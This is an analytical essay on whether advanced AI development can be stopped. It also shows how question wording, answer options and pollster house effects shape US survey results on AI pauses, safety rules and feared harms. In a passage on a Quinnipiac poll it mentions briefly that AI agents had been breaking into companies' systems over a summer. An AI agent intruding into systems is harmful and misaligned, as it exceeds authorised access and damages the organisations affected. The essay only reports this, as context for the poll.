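Researchers were predicting the success of machine intelligence long before pollsters asked about it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) trace the idea to 1961, when John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. This was a description of what would follow if people built such a machine, not a prediction that they would. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and claimed that AI was bound to surpass human intelligence.

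Governments adopted similar language. In a 2022 study cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that such predictions help to make themselves come true, because governments that promise an AI future invest in it and then need a return on the investment. RAND notes that the US AI Action Plan begins with the claim that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI.

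Oldenburg and Papyshev also accuse people who fear AI of treating its course as fixed. They compared one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. The charge doesn't fit the first camp well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international halt, which would make no sense if its staff thought nobody could stop AI. Its warning is conditional on people building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

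Executives have mostly relied on the narrower argument about competition from other countries. In 2023, Altman said that people in democracies should prefer OpenAI's success to that of authoritarian governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. By September 2026, Altman had endorsed a slowdown.

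People can also imply that AI is inevitable by never raising the option of not building it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox in 2023 that she found it strange to hear people urge caution with AGI when they could say that nobody needs it.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight. Leach grouped passages of the testimony by theme. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that it should advance American interests and values, and senators took up these ideas.

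William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. This is a good argument that nobody can abolish existing AI. It is a weaker argument against a ban on building more powerful AI, because nobody has written that software yet and its developers wouldn't have to publish it.

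Altman was less direct. He contrasted giving the public and its institutions time to get used to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that Altman left out a third option, which is not to build such a system.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, used the idea to dismiss some experts' calls for a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen", he said at the second hearing. He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter earlier that year. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

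Blumenthal correctly predicted that the leading labs wouldn't pause. But the reason he gave was that nobody was enforcing any rules, and Congress could have passed some, so he was partly predicting what he and his fellow senators would do. His remark therefore supports the claim that companies will build advanced AI, but not the claim that nobody can stop them.

Leach argues that the industry shaped how senators understood AI, but the evidence shows agreement more clearly than influence. Senator Cory Booker, like Dally, said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from others in the industry, or it may be a common figure of speech. Leach presents typical quotations and doesn't count how often witnesses disputed the claim. The study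 shows that senators and executives shared the idea and that one influential senator used it to argue against a pause, but it can't show that the testimony changed anyone's mind.

Leach also notes that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable while warning that the wrong regulation would hold it back. If American law can slow AI, its progress depends partly on what legislators choose. The witnesses could reasonably reply that American law would slow only American companies, but they would then be claiming that one country can't stop AI alone, not that nobody can.

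### Why nobody may be able to stop it

The best argument for inevitability is about the incentives of people and governments. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to build advanced AI. Building gives a country a large advantage if the other stops, and keeps it from falling behind if the other continues. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build even if both would prefer that neither did. Companies face the same choice, as Coxon described, and one that stops may also lose its investors and best staff.

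The argument gets stronger as the number of capable developers grows, because a ban has to stop every one of them. If three companies could build a dangerous system and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all three would hold back would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With ten companies it would be about 11%.

The number of groups able to build advanced AI grows as knowledge spreads. Researchers publish methods, employees move between companies, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, stresses that copying and reusing digital technology costs almost nothing. Héder argues that a small group of developers can therefore commit later generations to a technological path they never chose. This is a different kind of inevitability because it results from the decisions of a few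 people.

The case for expecting advanced AI also gets stronger over longer periods. Even a strict ban might have a 2% chance of failing in any given year. The chance of at least one failure would then be about 18% over ten years and about 64% over 50 years. Someone could reasonably conclude that advanced AI will come eventually whatever anyone does.

But that conclusion doesn't apply to the policy that most cautious people prefer. In Bryson Gillette's survey, more people wanted superhuman AI delayed until someone had shown it to be safe than wanted it banned forever. A ban that failed after ten years would still have given researchers ten more years to work on safety.

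The arithmetic also assumes that each company decides independently, but a law or treaty would bind all of them at once. The argument from rivalry assumes that each side would gain by building while the other stops. If both governments came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, each would have a reason to stop as long as it could check that the other had too. Most of the disagreement about whether AI can be stopped is therefore about how dangerous governments think it is and whether they could catch each other cheating.

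### Technological determinism and the precedents for turning back

Critics call the broadest form of the claim technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Eisikovits (2024) argues in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that people have reasoned the same way about the printing press and the car, whose dominance looks inevitable only in hindsight. He adds that the companies promoting the idea of inevitability make their money from the adoption of AI.

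The argument that determinism is a doctrine and not a finding is a good one. Determinists point to technologies that spread, but people have mostly forgotten the ones that societies abandoned or never funded, so history seems to contain only successes. The technologies that did spread also depended on choices. Leach describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed in the 1950s. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organization representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on it. Many people regarded such opponents as enemies of progress, although the dispute was about how officials had spent taxes.

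Langdon Winner, the political theorist who described the harvester in 1980, wrote that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as equipment, investment and habits build up. This contradicts determinism, but it also implies that the chance to change course may not last. Refuting determinism does not settle the matter for AI, because the argument from rivalry depends on the advantage that AI in particular offers. That argument could be right even if most technologies were easy to stop.

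Societies have reversed or restricted several technologies, though none of the precedents closely resembles advanced AI. Eisikovits cites the example of smartphones in schools. Phones seemed unavoidable for years, until evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health led American school districts to ban them. This is a fair precedent for keeping AI out of classrooms, but a school that bans phones isn't put at risk by a neighboring school that allows them, and phone makers went on making phones. The bans show that institutions can refuse to use a technology, but not that anyone can prevent its development.

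Genetically modified food is a better test of whether one region can hold out against others. Edelman's research found people about four times as likely to reject it as to be enthusiastic about it. European restrictions have kept these crops off most farms in the European Union for decades, even though American farmers plant them on a huge scale. The restrictions worked because Europe mostly wanted to protect its own fields and food. A country that refused to build superintelligence would not be protected if another country built it and lost control of it.

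Human cloning is a precedent for a technology apparently going unused. After scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning people, and there has been no confirmed case since. The basic method was public, as it is with AI. But a cloned child would give a government or company no military advantage and little profit, so almost nobody had a strong reason to break the rules.

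Nuclear weapons involve much the same rivalry as AI. Many countries could have built them, but only nine have them, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits nearly every other country not to acquire them. Inspectors can check for enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and hide. Developers of the most powerful AI likewise need scarce chips and very large data centers, which inspectors could find. But the treaty came after the first five nuclear powers had built their bombs, so it is a precedent for limiting the spread of a dangerous technology, not for preventing its invention. A thief could also copy a stolen AI model as often as they liked, which is impossible with a stolen bomb.

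The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to what a ban on superintelligence would need, since it bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Inspectors for an AI treaty would find it easier to locate data centers than to determine what was being trained in them.

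## How far the answers depend on the wording of the question

Any ban or treaty on advanced AI would need public support, and estimates of that support depend on which answers are counted. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. A campaigner could truthfully report that 30% want a halt or that 77% want AI development stopped or slowed. Polls often differ in this way, and comparing their questions explains many of the differences.

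### The questions on pace in 2026

Some pollsters ask how people feel about the speed of AI, and others ask what companies should do about it. Between May 9 and 11, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added a "don't know" option. The AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times offered three answers similar to those in the early May poll.

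The September polls asked about action on AI in different ways. The Straits Times reports that Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing. Politico's poll, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), asked people to choose between a pause and continued development. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. CBS News separated slowing AI from stopping it completely.

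| Survey | Answers | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | Moving too fast / at the right pace / too slowly | 71% / 27% / 2% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | Too quickly / about the right pace / too slowly / don't know | 65% / 22% / 1% / 12% |
| AP-NORC, October | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing down is good / bad / not sure or no answer | 55% / 13% / 32% |
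| Politico, September | Pause / continue / don't know | 48% / 31% / 22% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated / slow down / two other options or no opinion | 30% / 47% / 23% |
| CBS News, September | Slow down / stop completely | Most preferred slowing, "very few" stopping |

The two YouGov polls differ by 6 points on "too fast". Each has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is about 5 points, and the gap is probably not due to chance alone. The "don't know" option explains most of it. Among people who gave an opinion in the later poll, 74% thought AI was advancing too quickly, slightly more than the 71% in early May. Pew's February poll also had a "not sure" option, and its 63% rises to 75% among people who gave an opinion.

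AP-NORC's result doesn't fit this pattern. Its three answers add up to 99%, so leaving out people without an opinion barely changes the 64%, which is then about 10 points below Pew and the later YouGov poll. AP-NORC also found that 8% thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 1% or 2% in the other polls. Its poll came after the September warnings, which might have led more people to want a slower pace. The three pollsters use different panels, and that may matter more than the small differences in wording.

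Public First, the firm that ran Politico's poll, gets lower figures than other firms on more than one question. In April 2026 it found that 44% thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), which reproduces a Politico article. That is about 20 points below Pew's and YouGov's figures from the same half of the year. Pollsters call a consistent difference like this a house effect. It can come from the firm's panel, its weighting or the answer options it usually offers. Politico's 48% for a pause may therefore be lower than another firm would have found with the same wording.

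### Why support for a pause runs from 30% to 77%

Quinnipiac's poll offered a slowdown as an option, and it was the most popular answer, but Politico's poll did not offer one. The two firms polled in the same month, so they plausibly reached the same public. If they did, then for the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll to become the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's, about two in five of the people who preferred a slowdown would have had to choose a pause instead, and the rest would have chosen "continue" or "don't know". Politico's 48% would then include both people who want development to halt and people who only want it to slow down.

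News reports also leave it unclear what the pause would cover. Common Dreams quotes Politico's description, in which 48% favoured "pausing development of more advanced AI models". The Blaze describes the same people as wanting to pause AI development, and their opponents as wanting it to continue unabated. Under Politico's description, companies could still sell and adjust their existing models, but a reader of The Blaze could think that almost half the country wanted work on AI to stop.

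In Politico's poll, 22% of all respondents answered "don't know" on the pause, but only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters did. The share must have been much higher among everyone else, most of whom didn't vote. It was about a third if turnout in the sample matched turnout in the country. People who pay little attention to politics seem less likely to have thought about a pause, and a poll without a "don't know" option would have had to count them as for or against it.

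CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, while 30% chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll, where the halt would last only until someone had evaluated the systems. Bryson Gillette reports that just under two-thirds of respondents to the October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute supported an immediate pause until developers have proved that advanced AI is safe. That pause is stricter than Quinnipiac's, because proof is harder to supply than an evaluation, yet it got about twice the support. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey had just read a description of superhuman AI, and they could back the pause without giving up any other policy, whereas Quinnipiac made people pick one.

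People's support for a policy depends partly on the alternative they are offered. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, polled 1,228 Americans for Transformer, a news site about AI. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48% preferred a ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation, while 18% preferred no regulation. When the choice was between mandatory safety measures, with government approval before release, and no regulation, 73% chose the measures and 7% chose no regulation. Many of those who chose the ban may have wanted rules and picked it because the question didn't offer any, so the first result alone could overstate support for a ban.

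The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a later poll in which voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative the institute offered. The institute favours such rules and chose the alternatives, but Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, got a similar result. In its September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. That majority was larger than for any question about stopping, even though the question mentioned slower development.

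In most of these polls, majorities support slowing AI and imposing safety rules. Support for a halt is below half when people can choose a slowdown instead, but close to or above half when the only alternative is to carry on.

### Experiments that change only the wording

Comparisons between polls can't separate the effect of wording from the effects of the date, the panel and the other questions. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

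In April 2023 YouGov tested how the wording of a question affected support for a pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute had just published its open letter calling for a pause. YouGov first asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoting its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 69% were in favour and 13% against. Critics objected that the question gave only one side, so YouGov tested three versions on a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens.

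| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed pause alone | 57% | 22% |
| With the letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| With the letter, its warning and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the experiment was too small to establish that. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7.5 points, so the 4-point gap between the first two versions could be chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 10 points. The letter and its warning probably did not produce most of the support, because 57% supported the pause without hearing about either.

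More surprisingly, support for the original wording fell from 69% in the large poll to 61% in the experiment only days later, a drop larger than the margin of error. The large poll took place just after the letter came out, which may have raised support. YouGov also moved the question in the experiment, placing it after a series of questions about what might end the human race, but that would more naturally raise support than lower it. Whatever the cause, support for the same wording differed more between the two polls than support for three different wordings did within the experiment.

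Elsey and Moss (2023), two researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked about the same pause on April 14, 2023, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They worried that respondents would guess what answer the pollster wanted, so they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the figure of 1,000, and briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed. They estimated that 51% of Americans supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

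Elsey and Moss's estimate is 6 to 10 points below the three results of YouGov's experiment, and they suggested that their more neutral wording might be the reason. The neutral option in their Rethink Priorities poll seems to explain little of the difference, because 24% were neutral or didn't know, compared with 20% or 21% in YouGov's experiment who neither supported nor opposed the pause. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's experiment.

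Some of that gap could come from the sample. Elsey and Moss recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole population would have answered, given its mix of ages, incomes, education and so on. People on Prolific may be more at ease with AI than others of the same age and education, and the model can't correct for that. Since Elsey and Moss didn't also try YouGov's wording on their own sample, their poll gives a rough upper limit on the effect of neutral wording, which may have reduced support by as much as 10 points or hardly at all.

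Elsey and Moss found a much larger difference on another question. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts. In the Rethink Priorities poll three months later, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Opinion can't have improved that much in three months, when most polls showed it getting worse. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could suggest a hostile machine from a film. It also offered only three answers, so people who leaned slightly to one side probably chose "equal". Elsey and Moss offered several degrees of good and harm, so these people could show which way they leaned. Their use of a Prolific sample may account for some of the remaining difference.

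How a question describes AI can affect the answers because people have different things in mind when they hear the term. In June 2018, the Center for the Governance of AI gave each of 2,000 respondents one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) without defining it. It then listed ten products, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked which used the technology named. Of those who got the term "AI", 64% picked social robots and 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but most didn't pick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations.

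The term people were given changed their answers for nine of the ten products, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, the statistical appendix to the survey. On average, people given "automation" ticked about one more product than people given "AI", and people given "robotics" ticked about half a product fewer. People given "machine learning" ticked about the same number as people given "AI".

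In another experiment in the same survey, the center asked whether AI, robots, or AI and robots together "require careful management". About 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the three versions could be due to chance. This is consistent with the first experiment, because almost nobody opposes careful management of anything, so changing the term can't change the answers much. The term could matter a great deal when people are asked whether they would pause "AI", "superintelligence" or "chatbots", but nobody has published a comparable experiment on that question.

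The center also varied the time frame when it asked about job creation and job loss, giving some people no date and others 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers didn't differ measurably, and about a quarter of each group said they didn't know. Many people seem to answer from a general sense of whether AI is good or bad for jobs, without picturing a particular year.

Time frames mattered more when Elsey and Moss asked the same people about two of them. They found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov, which set no time limit, had found 44% who thought it at least somewhat likely. People who see two time frames notice the difference and adjust their second answer, which may be why the dates made no difference in the center's experiment, where each person saw only one.

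### Predictions that don't fit together

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of Americans, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a person can do, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

These shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have given more than one of the answers. Since 61% chose one and 64% chose another, at least 25% of Americans must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass people and that it would do everything people can. By the same calculation, at least 14% thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would destroy humanity. These are minimums, and the real overlaps were probably larger.

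Neither pair is a strict contradiction. AI could match people at every task without exceeding them, and a system less intelligent than people could still kill everyone, for instance if a government gave it control of weapons. But few people can have worked out such a scenario before answering. More likely, many took "somewhat likely" to mean "possible" and agreed with each prediction as it came, which is a form of acquiescence.

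Bryson Gillette's survey, taken at about the same time, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It asked whether somebody would develop superhuman AI or something would prevent it, and 67% thought somebody would. In the Yahoo poll, 61% called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Nobody can consistently hold both views, so if the samples were similar, the two results should total at most 100%, but they total 128%. If both questions drew too much agreement equally, each result was about 14 points too high. If the whole error lay in the Yahoo poll, which is more plausible because Bryson Gillette offered people the opposite outcome, Yahoo's 61% was 28 points too high.

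Applying the same correction to the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity gives a share between 25% and 39%. In a Jain poll from late May and early June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, which is near the bottom of that range. The Economist/YouGov poll of the same days was slightly below it, with 22% agreeing that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die", while 50% disagreed and 28% weren't sure. The correction is crude, since people don't go along with every statement equally, but it brings the polls' results much closer together.

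The 22% also shows that acquiescence has limits. The Economist/YouGov poll presented that statement with four others in the same agree-or-disagree format. Agreement with the others ran from 54%, for the statement that AI will change jobs much as earlier tools did, to 83%, for the statement that AI feels neither joy nor pain. If most people agreed with whatever they read, agreement wouldn't range from 22% to 83%. Similarly, almost half of the Americans in the survey by University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, but only 35.6% agreed with the opposite moral claim, that it would be irresponsible not to create it. Acquiescence has more effect when a statement is mild or unfamiliar than when it is extreme or touches on something people already believe.

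People also support competing policies when surveys ask about each one separately. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. Those answers can be consistent, since a person could want a pause now and slow development afterwards. But neither figure measures how many people would choose that policy if they could have only one.

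In YouGov's 2023 poll on extinction, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be worried about humanity ending. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, so people will tend to report more concern when asked about extinction from AI than when asked a general question and left to think of AI themselves.

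### Safety or the lead over China

A forced choice removes much of the acquiescence, but the answers then depend a lot on how the two sides are worded. Public First's 2024 question and the Reuters and Ipsos question from September 2026 seem to measure the same preference, yet people favoured speed in one and safety in the other. Results from similar questions that other pollsters asked in between help to explain the difference.

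TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports on an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 people from June 2024. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on the American Fox News poll of December 2025, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports on a 2025 poll by Axios and Harris.

| Survey | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious / fast |
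|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 35% / 43% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Go as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution |
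| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite errors | 77% / 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage risks to the United States | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% / 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure that AI is safe and responsible | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% / 23% |

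Public First's poll is the only one in which more people chose speed than caution. The passage of time can't be the main reason, because the AI Policy Institute found a large majority for caution in the same year. The mention of China can't be the main reason either, because Fox's question also mentioned China and got the most lopsided result for caution. Another question in the AI Policy Institute's poll offered a choice between building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and using America's advantage to stop any country from building it. 23% chose to outpace China, and 50% chose to stop every country.

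Public First's question differed from the others because respondents could choose responsible development only by accepting that China might take the lead. Fox and Reuters/Ipsos presented the lead as a reason for going fast but didn't tell people that being careful would lose it, so a respondent could choose safety and assume that America would stay ahead. The AI Policy Institute even gave the careful option a security benefit. Axios and Harris did mention a drawback of caution, slower progress, but a company taking longer over a product is a much smaller loss than a rival country overtaking the United States.

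The timing of the polls also matters. Reuters and Ipsos polled during the September 2026 warnings, whereas Public First polled in 2024, when far fewer people had heard anyone in the industry warn about its own products. The polls also differed in how many respondents chose neither side, with 22% in the Public First poll and 4% in the Reuters and Ipsos poll. Leaving these people out doesn't reduce the difference, since speed then led by 55% to 45% in 2024 and safety led by 76% to 24% in 2026. The drawback named in the question probably accounts for most of the gap, but its exact share is unknown because nobody has put both versions to the same sample.

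Which version is fairer depends on whether caution would make America lose its lead. People who think the United States could slow down and stay ahead, or that China would agree to slow down too, will find Public First's question loaded, while those who expect China to overtake a cautious America will think the other questions leave out the real choice.

In 2018, the Center for the Governance of AI asked about the two aims separately instead of making people choose between them. It asked whether people agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether they agreed that it should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. The answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many Americans may see the two aims as compatible, in which case a forced choice makes them give up something they want.

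### More negative than positive

The most consistent result across pollsters is that more Americans are negative than positive about AI. In November 2026, Roser's comparison for Our World in Data found this in all five of the surveys he examined, but the size of the gap varied widely. Six results from 2026 have the same pattern, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey and two questions from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reports.

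| Survey and subject | Negative | Positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI's effect on society | 39% | 11% | 28 points |
| Annenberg: effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% | 25 points |
| NBC News: feelings about AI | 46% | 26% | 20 points |
| The Economist/YouGov, early May: long-term effect on society | 51% | 25% | 26 points |
| Quinnipiac: harm or good in daily life | 53% | 34% | 19 points |
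| NBC News: costs or benefits | 57% | 34% | 23 points |

Across questions, the share of negative answers varies by 18 points, from well under half to a clear majority, and the share of positive answers varies by 23. The lead of negative over positive answers is a steadier measure, at around 20 to 30 points, and varies by only 9. Both shares are lower when a question gives people an easy way to stay neutral and higher when it asks them to choose. NBC asked the same voters two questions in the same week, and the negative share was 11 points higher when the question was about costs and benefits than when it was about their feelings. A headline that "most Americans" are against AI, or that only a minority are, may therefore reflect the format of the question.

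Even whether negative or positive answers are more common depends on whether the question is about the economy or the respondent. In The Economist/YouGov poll of late May 2026, 41% expected AI's effect on the American economy to be mainly negative and 17% mainly positive, but 35% expected its effect on them personally to be negative and 37% positive.

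## Which dangers people mean, and how much they weigh in politics

Most poll questions about AI measure how worried people are but not what worries them. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity and someone who expects it to make schoolchildren lazy can both choose "very concerned". The difference matters when campaigners cite these polls, because a ban on superintelligence would not address the second worry.

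### The dangers people name

In June 2025, Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues sorted the replies into themes, and one reply could fall under several. The most common theme, at 27%, was that AI would erode human skills and connections, such as by making people lazy or less able to think critically. The next most common were harm to accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime or other malicious uses (11%).

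These are shares of the 57%, so about 15% of all adults gave the loss of human skills as a reason and about 10% gave control. Probably fewer than 10% were thinking of machines escaping human control. Kennedy and colleagues illustrate the control theme with a reply from a man in his sixties whose complaint was mainly about politics, since he thought society would be too slow to regulate AI.

The rest of the survey supports the finding about human skills. Among all adults, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to expect people to get worse at creative thinking (61% to 42%) and at forming relationships (58% to 40%). This may partly explain why concern has risen so much among the young.

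Job losses aren't among the four themes that Kennedy and colleagues describe, although the year before, about two-thirds of Americans had told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs. People may expect something to happen without thinking of it as the main risk. Few people bring up extinction either, but over a third choose one of the gravest answers when a pollster asks about it directly. The Pew survey came more than a year before the warnings of September 2026, so more people might mention extinction now.

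That month, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans were chosen by 52% and AI agents by 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Most people were more concerned about humans even though AI agents had been breaking into companies' systems all summer.

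Some of the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival may have been thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Since 52% were more worried about misuse than about autonomous agents, at least a quarter of Americans were in both groups. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, but the question only asked which worry was greater, so someone who was very worried about both had to pick one.

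In everyday use, "control" also means that a person should make the final decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about five kinds of decision, including who gets a job, a loan or parole. For each kind, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone, and about half (45% to 54%) wanted it kept out altogether.

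This makes it harder to interpret the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 2026, in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Some presumably meant that a judge rather than an AI should decide on parole, and others that nobody should build a machine that people can't switch off. The wording covers both, and few people would call human control unimportant.

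About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, so well over half of adults must have rated both aims highly important. According to the Los Angeles Times, most also gave a high priority to economic growth and limiting environmental harm, but only around half did so for innovation and competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so the poll doesn't show which aims they would give up for others. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, also mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator* in his interview.

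### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the extinction warnings would expect people like Theusch to be rare. They argue that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. The scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial along these lines in 2023.

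Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim with three online experiments in 2024. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, the paid research website that Elsey and Moss used. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

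Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

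The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. People who saw them rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would mean that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

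| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
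| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted values correct for the number of tests.

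Six of the seven effects are positive, so if reading about extinction changed anything, it made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception is the May result on impact, which is as large as any other effect in the study and only just missed the significance threshold after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more people and found a small rise. The June P value implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any distraction in June was very small.

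The May and June results on impact still differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while June participants rated them all. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The article's summary, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, fits the data better than its title, which flatly denies any distraction.

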